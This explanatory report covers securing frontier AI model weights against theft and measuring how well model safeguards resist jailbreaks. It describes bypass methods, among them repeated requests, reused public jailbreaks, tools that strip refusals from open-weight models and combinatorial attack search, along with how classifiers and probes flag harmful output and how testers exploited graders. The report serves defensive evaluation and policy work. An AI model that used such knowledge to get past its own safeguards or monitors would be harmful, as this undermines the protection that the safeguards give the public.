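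SL5 requires eight layers of security. Except for copies in production use, the weights must stay on a completely isolated network, and no one is allowed near them unsupervised. The company must either make its own critical hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable supplier. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

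The claimed protection becomes less certain at higher security levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An auditor could therefore establish that a company has put the SL4 measures in place, but whether they would keep out a foreign intelligence agency is still a matter of opinion.

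### Why a clean record proves little

A data centre that is secure enough against a criminal gang can be far too weak against a state. Which attacker to plan for depends partly on what the model could do for them, which is why Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard does not cover attacks by the best-resourced states. It also depends on where the company is. RAND mostly assumes a foreign state working in secret, and warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operations against domestic targets.

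The type of attacker also affects how much a company can conclude from never having discovered a theft. Thieves copy the weights, so nothing goes missing. The leaks of Meta's Llama and of a model from the French company Mistral became known because the files appeared online, but a spy agency would keep its copy secret. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. Most advanced intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them.

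If no theft of a company's weights has become public, that is decent evidence that amateurs haven't stolen them, but almost no evidence that states haven't. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that someone has stolen the weights. If the thief would be an amateur whose theft would become public 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance to about 4%. If the thief would be a state whose theft would become public only 10% of the time, hearing nothing lowers the chance only to about 28%. (With p for the original chance and d for the chance that a theft becomes public, the new chance is p(1 − d)/(1 − pd).)

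### Testing a level

Companies can look for better evidence by attacking their own systems. Under RAND's benchmarks, internal reviews are enough for SL1, and SL2 adds mandatory outside reviews. At SL3, an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the company's designs and code looks for ways in. Testers also try to get into the buildings and check what a dishonest employee could do. At SL4, they actually try to extract the weights, by hand and with automated tools.

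These exercises are better at disproving a level than at proving one. If ten testers with $1 million get the weights out, the company isn't at SL3. If they fail, the system has withstood one team of roughly OC3 strength, which says little about how it would do against a state. No company is going to hire 1,000 people for several years to test SL5, and private testers lack a state's unpublished techniques. That is why Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes that the US government attack strategically important AI systems every quarter. The National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would lead these exercises, using zero-days, physical intrusion and insider credentials. (Nevo was also the lead author of RAND's study.)

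An audit checks whether the required measures exist and work as described. It can cover weaknesses that no tester tried, but it can't correct a mistake in the list of measures. RAND warns that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A separate RAND study looked at how sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security standards. It names verification as one of four foundations of a working regime, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and enforcement.

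### Limiting how fast data can leave

For a thief, the main drawback of a weights file is its size. If the file contains S bytes and has to leave through a connection that carries r bytes a second, the theft takes at least S/r seconds. For 2 terabytes of weights and a limit of 1 megabyte a second, that is

2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days.

At 100 megabytes a second, an attacker could copy the whole file in under six hours. The slower connection gives the company's monitoring team about three weeks to notice a steady stream of unexplained data and cut it off. RAND's SL4 benchmark calls for the limit on transfer speed to be built into hardware, so that an attacker who has taken over the software can't simply raise it.

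A thief may be able to cut the 23 days to less than six by storing each weight less precisely, which could shrink the file to a quarter of its size. Someone who reaches the machines in person could carry the weights out on a pocket-sized 2-terabyte drive, so the limit is only useful alongside guards and searches.

Three weeks may not be long enough to catch an intruder if intrusions typically last for years. Delaying a thief for six years would require limiting outgoing data to about 10 kilobytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, the system could still send out about 2,500 tokens a second, which might be enough for a research team but not for a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them incredibly useful and easy to live with, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have disagreed partly because they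 made different assumptions about how much data the system has to send out.

### A draft standard for SL5

The limit on outgoing data is central to the most detailed public plan for reaching SL5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues wrote this preliminary draft (version 0.1, March 2026) for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security engineers from frontier AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its goal is for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to.

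The draft contains 43 controls in ten groups, all adapted from a US government catalogue. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, and a complete standard would add many more from existing high-security rules. Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no external connections. Within that network, the computers that handle the weights sit in "weight enclaves", which run only code the company has tested and signed. Each enclave has a physical limit on outgoing data, low enough to make theft infeasible even if nobody notices the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues don't specify the limit. They assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave, and they call for other controls where that isn't true.

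One reason to start early is that the secure areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings with radio shielding, which is difficult to add to an ordinary data centre later. Chips also take years, because designers have to include the security features before manufacturing begins. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the host computer's processor for some of the protection that SL5 requires, and that commercial chip makers don't claim their chips resist physical attacks. Companies would also have to set up a vetting programme with five levels of staff sensitivity. Only people at the top level could enter the secure areas unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times.

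Some problems remain unsolved. A private company can't investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. Nobody has a reliable way to screen incoming data for material designed to sabotage a model. The company's own security chief or site manager would certify its facilities, and Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

The draft is mainly for a company whose AI systems are close to automating its research, and the network it describes has no publicly accessible parts. A model that serves customers would need a different design. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes SL5 facilities for running trained models, using devices that let data through in only one direction. These facilities would have limited connectivity and fixed software, so SL5 looks more suitable for a small group of controlled users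 than for a mass-market product that its developer updates every few weeks.

### What developers say about their own security

Developers' published commitments have been much more modest. Anthropic's ASL-3 Standard covers roughly the same outsiders as SL3, but it excludes employees with access to the systems that process the weights, whom RAND includes. According to Nevo, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. Nevo also found no concrete security commitments in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents often, so Nevo's descriptions may be out of date.

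A commitment also doesn't show what level a company has reached. In *Security*, a talk that May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody states these levels publicly. She also said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops, which by itself would put a company below SL2.

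Other estimates differ. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. *After Mythos*, a set of policy proposals from the think tank IAPS, describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states, which would mean they haven't reached SL3. None of these estimates or company commitments is the published result of an outside test, so they are weak evidence that any particular company has passed a threshold.

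### Whether any level can stop a determined state

Sceptics can point to a long record of severe breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security. RAND's examples include US intelligence agencies, Iran's nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. Nevo writes that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a top-priority state operation, and expects such facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars to build.

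Security can be worth having even if a state could eventually defeat it. The most capable states run only a handful of OC5 operations, so a company that only an OC5 operation can breach is protected from the far more numerous OC4 attempts. Thiergart similarly thinks that defenders can at least make attacks much more expensive. This is a good argument for building SL5 facilities, but it doesn't justify treating the weights inside them as certainly safe.

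A more practical objection is that such strict security would hinder research. Under the SL5 draft, researchers couldn't write and run code interactively inside the weight enclaves. Training one model across several sites might become infeasible, because any transfer above the data limit would have to be made on encrypted drives. Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that US security clearances take too long for the industry.

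Nevo replies that the United States should develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them, which wouldn't in itself slow anyone down. That answers the objection to preparing for SL5, but not to operating under it. A company would need SL5 most when its models were speeding up its own research, which is also when delays would set it back most. Nevo acknowledges that a company that invests heavily in security on its own is at a disadvantage, so companies may not operate under SL5 unless their rivals do too. Better interfaces would help somewhat, since more people can safely work with the weights if none of them can copy the file.

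AI assistance for attackers could also make the classes outdated, because RAND's scores reflect what was feasible in 2024. By May 2025, according to Thiergart, someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system. *The AI Security Landscape*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If AI agents can do the work of most of the ten professionals in an OC3 group, one criminal with a modest budget might be able to mount an OC3 operation.

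The class definitions still apply when AI does some of an attacker's work, because an operation belongs in OC3 if it is about as capable as ten professionals with $1 million, however it achieves that. SL3 therefore means the same thing as before, but many more people may be able to launch the attacks it is supposed to stop, and new attacks may require new measures. AI does less to replace a state's other advantages, such as legal cover, access to communications networks and agents who can enter a building. Defenders can use AI too, but Nevo expects them to be slower because they have to evaluate and approve new tools before relying on them.

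### Copying a model without taking its weights

An attacker can also copy much of what a model can do without stealing its weights. In distillation, the attacker sends the model many prompts and trains another model to imitate the answers. RAND counts this among its 38 attack methods, and its SL3 benchmark includes a limit on how much one set of credentials can use the model. Most of its experts agreed, though, that both the threat and the defences were very uncertain.

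A limit on outgoing data hardly affects distillation. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, so sending them over the 1-megabyte-a-second connection would take a little over an hour, compared with 23 days for the weights. Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect for this reason, but a company that sells access to a model has to give its customers the outputs. Refusals help a little, because a copyist can't collect answers the model refuses to give, but they don't protect general abilities such as programming. The copyist can also run the distilled model without the original developer's classifiers or monitoring.

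Weight security doesn't protect research know-how either. RAND reports that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who learns a new training method still needs computing power, data and skilled staff to use it, whereas stolen weights are useful immediately. But the method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Thiergart points out that it may be only a couple of lines of code. No practical limit on outgoing data would prevent the theft of something that small.

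RAND therefore gave know-how its own five security levels in 2026. The main defence is compartmentalisation, so that few people know a complete method. Some of the 44 ways to steal know-how, such as drawing a researcher out in conversation, have no equivalent for weights. A company can reasonably choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its know-how, for example if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. In that case, a rival state with enough computing power might find it easier to steal the methods and train its own model, with whatever safeguards it chose.

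## How resistance to jailbreaks is measured

To find out how hard a model's safeguards are to get past, people or programs have to attack them. The result depends on how skilled the attackers are, what they ask for and how long they keep trying. A company can use the file size and connection speed to calculate the minimum time it would take to steal its weights, but nobody can make a similar calculation for a jailbreak.

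### An evaluation in five steps

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) proposed a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards. The full paper, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, comes with a template for developers to fill in. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first big test of its classifiers. Anthropic published the test shortly before AISI proposed the procedure, so the test wasn't following it, but it illustrates most of the steps.

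The developer starts by stating what the safeguards must prevent. AISI suggests deriving this requirement from the usage policy, which usually says what users must not do. Sharma and colleagues required their safeguards to stop universal jailbreaks for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon involves many steps, and because people without expert training can't check the answers they get and so need a reliable source.

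Next, the developer describes its safeguards. AISI divides these into safeguards that act on what a user does with the system, those that keep people from accessing it, and those that keep the others working over time. Anthropic was testing two classifiers, one that checked the user's prompt and one that could cut off the answer partway through. They are called "constitutional" because their training examples were based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

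The third step is to gather evidence, such as red-teaming results or the system's responses to stored attack prompts. AISI wants third parties to collect some of this evidence or to check it. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack one version of their system and tested another with thousands of stored prompts.

The developer then plans when to test again, since new jailbreaks can make an old result worthless. Finally, it decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and writes down why. AISI would like outsiders to review this justification and the public to see at least a redacted version. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example written as a safety case.

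The procedure sets no passing threshold, so a developer could complete all five steps with an easy requirement and a generous reading of its own evidence. Someone reading the justification could at least see that it had done so.

### What the measures leave out

Testers use several measures of robustness, and each omits something an attacker or an ordinary user would care about.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
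|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Share of a fixed set of attacks that obtain the forbidden result | Attacks that nobody has written yet, and how many tries an attacker gets |
| Expert time | Hours a skilled tester needs to find a first universal jailbreak | How quickly other people can use the jailbreak once it circulates |
| Money | What an attacker spends on labour, tools and use of the model | Tools and skills the attacker already has |
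| Coverage | Share of the questions in a harm category that one jailbreak unlocks | Whether those are the questions a weapon-builder needs answered |
| Answer quality | Detail and accuracy, compared with the same model without safeguards | Whether a beginner could act on the answer |
| Wrongful refusals | Share of harmless requests that the system blocks | Whether a few groups, such as chemists, get most of the refusals |

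An attack success rate means little without a baseline. Sharma and colleagues ran a sample of their testers' prompts against several versions of a model. Only about 16% of the attacks succeeded against a version with no safety training, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get them past the safeguards. Refusal training alone lowered the rate to about 14%, adding the prompt classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers made a big difference, but saying that the safeguards blocked 99.5% of attacks would greatly exaggerate it, since about 84% failed against the version with no safety training.

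Coverage depends on the choice of questions. In the same test, more than 30 reports gave a passable answer to the easiest question, but only four did so for the hardest. A developer that chose its questions poorly, or to suit itself, could get almost any result. The cut-off for calling a jailbreak "universal" also varies. This mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic described the bypass behind the Fable 5 export controls as "narrow, non-universal", a phrase Willison quotes in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*.

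A jailbreak can make a model's answers much worse, because the model has to cope with a contorted prompt as well as the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on Claude Opus 4 in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model normally got 74.2% right. Under one jailbreak it got 49%, and under another 32.3%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so an attacker using the second jailbreak would get very unreliable answers. Cunningham and colleagues were more worried by the gap between the two, which suggests that someone could design a jailbreak that reduces the model's accuracy even less than the first did.

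### One success in a thousand attempts

Even a failure rate far below the 8.5% in OpenAI's cyber tests of Astra gives poor protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each jailbreak attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%. The chance reaches 50% after about 693 attempts, which a program could make in an afternoon.

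The developer can reduce the number of attempts, n, instead of the success rate per attempt, p. If it bans each account after 20 blocked attempts, an attacker with one account has only about a 2% chance of success. An attacker with 50 accounts again has 1,000 attempts and a 63% chance. Whether a rate of 0.1% is low enough therefore depends partly on how well the developer links accounts that belong to the same attacker.

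Independence is also a strong assumption. An average success rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, or that one prompt in a thousand works every time. The second case is much worse, because whoever finds that prompt can reuse it on the next question and share it with others. Attackers also learn from their failures, so their later attempts tend to be better.

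To be 95% confident that the probability p of an attempt succeeding is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a single success, since 0.999^3000 ≈ 5%. The result applies only to attacks like those tested.

### Stored prompts, search programs and people

The easiest test to run uses a fixed set of attack prompts and counts how many succeed. It is quick and repeatable, so a developer can run it on every new version. The system card for Astra, OpenAI's published document on the model's abilities and safety, describes regression tests of this kind, which check that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work. Astra's big lead over GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's cyber tests is a real improvement on those prompts. But if the set contains jailbreaks that testers found by attacking Sol, Sol was bound to do badly on it, and the set may not yet include the attacks that would work best on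 Astra.

Defences that pass fixed tests often fail against attackers who adapt to them. In 2025, for example, Sharma and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifiers on a set of stored attacks, including types that were not in the training data. The attacks' success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to less than 5% with them, and no single way of altering the prompts unlocked all ten questions. People later attacked a system with the same two-classifier design and found four jailbreaks that unlocked every target question, which took an average of 27 hours each.

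Automated search programs do some of the adapting by generating attacks, checking which come closest to working and trying variations. OpenAI used its newest internal attack programs on Astra, and in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated search can run without breaks, but it optimizes for its scoring rule, so a flawed rule can lead it to attacks that produce useless answers. It also makes measurements in expert hours harder to interpret, because someone with a good search program can do much more in an hour than someone without one.

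Human experts can pursue an odd response that a program would ignore, but their work takes more resources. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains that red-teamers usually cover fewer topics than automated tests do and try each scenario only once. AISI was therefore piloting three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, and worrying results lead to one or two weeks of partly manual work. If that also finds something serious, full red-teaming follows and can take several more weeks. AISI acknowledged that a false negative in an early tier could mean that nobody runs the later ones.

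A bug bounty attracts more people by paying for results. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that would get answers to all five of its biology safety questions in a fresh chat without setting off moderation, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). Applicants needed experience in red-teaming, security or biosecurity, and had about three months to test. The bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, one of OpenAI's coding products. An unclaimed prize would have been some evidence about the safeguards there, but none about those in ChatGPT, which might be configured differently.

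Governments can test a model before its public release, using knowledge about weapons and attackers that companies lack. But the developer may keep changing the safeguards until release, so the test results may not apply to the released version. AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports.

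### Anthropic's classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has published more detail than most developers about how it measures robustness. For the 2025 test, it worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. About 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 actively took part. The testers had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, preferably with one jailbreak, and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours testing (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports.

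To grade the answers, the researchers put the questions to a model without safeguards, then had a language model turn that model's responses into a rubric, a list of points a useful answer would contain. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unprotected model's average. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, but none passed on all ten. When the researchers required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five.

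This result was strong, but the classifiers tested were unusable because they would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The version that Anthropic considered practical refused only 0.38 percentage points more than the unguarded model did, but the bounty hunters never attacked it. The 2025 evidence of robustness therefore came from a different system than the evidence of usability.

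Cunningham and colleagues (2026) compare four systems, each of which human testers attacked and Anthropic also measured on real traffic. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a jailbreak whose answers scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's on six or more of eight questions.

| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
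|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Newest system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first system classifies the answer without using the prompt that led to it. The second classifies the prompt and answer together, which makes it harder to disguise an answer but costs more. The third saves money by running a small classifier on every exchange and passing only suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a larger classifier.

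The newest system replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. While the main model writes, the probe takes the activations the model has already computed, multiplies each by a learned number and adds up the results to get a harm score. This costs almost nothing. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word wouldn't condemn a harmless answer. When the score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a larger classifier examines the exchange as well, and the system combines the two:

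final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works better than either part alone, apparently because the two make different mistakes.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No jailbreak succeeded on all eight questions. The system refused one in 2,000 requests in real traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so it would have blocked a smaller share of harmless requests. Chemists and biologists probably have harmless requests blocked more often than the average user. Sharma and colleagues found that the older classifiers' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues report that the probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the small classifiers did.

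In the table, the newest system appears nearly four times as robust as the oldest, but its rate is based on a single success. If it were as weak as the oldest system, testers would have expected 198 × 0.0187 ≈ 3.7 successes, and they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. (If the expected number is λ, the chance of at most one success is e^(−λ)(1 + λ).) The tests also differed, because Anthropic had replaced four of the eight questions for the two later systems, raised the top prize to $35,000 and shifted the rewards towards broader jailbreaks. The newest system is probably more robust than the oldest, but these results don't establish by how much. The savings in compute are much better established.

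The finding that nobody completely broke the newest system also depends on the cut-off for a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues define one in a footnote as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of eight, so it seems to count as universal by that definition, though it wouldn't if the cut-off were all eight.

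No bounty hunter unlocked all eight questions on the two-stage system, the third in the table, in 569,000 attempts. But according to another of their footnotes, experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The clean bounty result therefore did not reveal what the best attackers could do, yet the main published evidence for the fourth system's robustness is also a clean bounty result.

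### From ten minutes to seven hours

AISI often reports how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer forbidden questions about biology, using a publicly known weakness. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations".

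That description is too broad, because the comparison covers one pair of models in biology, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found much more limited progress for other kinds of misuse and for some developers' systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, an AISI tester estimated that jailbreaking the latest models at the time took from about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the developer. The tester also explained that users sometimes post shocking answers from a model that looked very robust in its system card, which can happen because developers have put most of their effort into a few kinds of request.

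Later results don't continue the steep rise, though they concern cyber misuse rather than biology. In spring 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to Penligent, a security vendor, OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 reports that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. As of December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and the jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

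A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to break is still much better than one that takes ten minutes. AISI expects a novice to need far longer, and the developer has more chances to notice someone inventing a jailbreak than someone copying one from the internet. But if the expert posts the jailbreak, the next user may again need only ten minutes, until the developer fixes the problem.

Greater capability alone probably won't make models more resistant to jailbreaks. AISI compared models' scores on a set of hard science questions with their resistance to attacks from a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance). It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences, which suggests that a company with weak safeguards could improve them.

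### Grader error

Most tests produce too many answers for experts to read, so a language model grades them. Its mistakes matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 attacks succeed, and that the grader identifies all 10 but also counts 1% of the failures as successes. It will report about 110 successes, only 10 of them real. Experts can correct this by reading the 110 answers. If the grader instead misses real successes, experts would have to search thousands of apparent failures to find them.

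People who earn money from a grader's scores will also look for its weaknesses. In Anthropic's 2025 test, the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited the rubric. Some testers reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, while others got the model to write answers so long that they earned points for their length. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the grading was the weakest part of the system. They think many high-scoring answers would have helped an attacker much less than the scores implied, so in this respect the test probably made the classifiers look worse than they were.

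A programming error explained one report that seemed to contain a true universal jailbreak. The error let users see up to 128 more tokens after the answer classifier had triggered a stop. The researchers didn't count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a study of classifiers. A customer or regulator should count it against the system, because an attacker doesn't care which part failed. Cunningham and colleagues treat reliable infrastructure as a security requirement for the same reason.

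AISI calibrates its automated graders against scores from human experts, and it has published a statistical framework for checking how reliable such graders are, according to AISI's list of its work. But even a perfect grader would only establish that an answer contains the right information. AISI cautions that its figures for forbidden answers may not indicate risk, because they don't measure whether a beginner could use the information.

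### Who attacks, with what access, and who pays

A total of several thousand hours can make a test look more thorough than it was. In 2025, Anthropic's 183 testers spent 4,720 hours in total, or about 26 hours each. The one jailbreak that unlocked all eight questions on the second system in the table took its inventor 100 hours. Many part-time testers might never find a jailbreak like that, even if their combined hours were far higher. The longest effort by one skilled person or team is therefore more informative than the total for judging resistance to an attacker who is prepared to spend a year on a weapon.

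Testers may also have more help than real attackers do. In 2025, Anthropic explained the design of the system to its testers and, for most of the programme, let them resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. According to Penligent, AISI's testers had extensive "grey-box" access to GPT-5.6, meaning some inside knowledge or privileges that ordinary users lack. Such help makes a test harsher, and a short test with good access can substitute for a longer attack without it. But two six-hour results may represent very different levels of protection if the testers had different access, so a result in hours is hard to interpret unless the tester also discloses the access.

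In most of these tests, the developer either paid the testers or supplied something they depended on. Anthropic chose the questions, set the pass mark, paid the prizes and wrote the papers, though it also published unflattering details, including the 44% refusal rate and the expert jailbreaks of the two-stage system. AISI's staff work for the government, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but they test many models under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked the results could presumably stop cooperating. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that OpenAI supplied the cyber requests for the GPT-5.5 test. This hardly mattered, because the jailbreak worked on all of them. If the jailbreak had failed, a sceptic could have asked whether OpenAI had supplied the requests its safeguards handled best.

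Failure to break a system is weaker evidence of its robustness when the attackers were offered little money. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in 2025, or about $20 for each estimated hour of work. That average includes the majority of participants, who won nothing, but it is low pay for a skilled security researcher, and Sharma and colleagues accept that bigger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Even the later top prize of $35,000 would not tempt someone who could sell a working jailbreak for more, or who wanted to use it.

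## When a safeguard counts as trivially bypassed

Some safeguards can be bypassed without a $35,000 prize to motivate attackers. Critics tend to call such a bypass "trivial", which can mean that it costs little, takes no skill, is already public, or is something other developers already prevent. These properties often occur together, but they support different conclusions. The first three affect how many people can use the bypass, while the fourth is better evidence of whether the developer is at fault.

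### Four meanings of "trivial"

Repeating a request is the bypass that takes the least skill. Timm and colleagues sent 180 technical requests about weapons and hacking to four leading models, ten times each, without a jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did so for one request each, and Claude Fable 5 for none.

A bypass can be easy to use without being public. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people who discover a jailbreak keep it secret so that companies won't close the loophole. Those people may find it easy to use, but nobody else can use it, and it is hard to blame a developer for not fixing something it has never seen.

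Some bypasses are trivial in every sense. When FAR.AI tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro for *Security Stress Test* (2026), a public jailbreak for the model's predecessor worked unchanged. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain tested. Other developers would probably have blocked that exact prompt, since Timm and colleagues expect companies to patch widely circulated attacks.

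For open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, a bypass can be trivial in one sense but not another. Futurism's *New Tools Strip AI Guardrails In Minutes*, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, describes a free program that automatically removes a model's refusals and requires little expertise and no special hardware. It took less than ten minutes on Meta's Llama 3.3. This bypass is cheap, easy and public. But Google, whose Gemma 3 model also lost its refusals, called the technique a known challenge "facing all open models". If Google is right, it didn't neglect a defence that its competitors have. That might excuse Google from a charge of carelessness, but anyone deciding whether to rely on Gemma's refusals should still conclude that they offer almost no protection against a person who wants to remove them.

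| Bypass | Cheap? | Needs no skill? | Already public? | Do other developers prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old jailbreak used on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Removing refusals from Llama 3.3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, by Google's account |
| Random combinations of known techniques used on Grok 4.5 | Yes | Little, with the right software | The parts mostly are, but not the combinations | Yes |
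| AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | Fairly, at six hours of work | No, it took experts | No | Apparently not |

### A floor made of other companies' defences

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or how they compare across models. The Minimal Standard for Safeguards by Timm and colleagues, which FAR.AI published in July 2026, sets minimum expectations without trying to settle how robust a model ought to be. Under it, a model should have the known defences that are already common in the industry, and those defences should hold against attacks that are easy to find.

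The safeguards should stop any known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks from reliably producing practical help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The list has 67 building blocks, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, and the other 44 strengthen it, disguise it or follow up on the answer. Software can combine them into more than 100 million attacks.

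Timm and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks were universal using 72 harmful requests in each of five domains (counting radiological and nuclear weapons as one). Half the requests were technical and half were plainly malicious. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so they screened the attacks first. An attack had to work on at least half of a sample of eight requests, then on at least half of a new sample of 24, before they tried it on all 72. It counted as universal in that domain if it succeeded on three quarters of them, or 54. An attack succeeded on a request only if automated graders found that the answer was compliant and relevant and included at least half of the harmful details on a prepared list.

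This is a demanding definition of failure. A model could still pass if a jailbreak worked on 50 of the 72 explosives requests, even though those answers could greatly help someone build a bomb.

Timm and colleagues give several other reasons why passing doesn't make a model secure. The standard leaves out many jailbreaks and kinds of harm, and it covers only static attacks, which don't adapt to the model's responses. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. Failing is more informative than passing, because it means people can break the model with methods that other developers already stop.

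### What happened to the four models

FAR.AI ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones on each model. One experienced red-teamer built the expert-guided set from the same components, leaving out those that rarely work.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
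| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200, if one exists |

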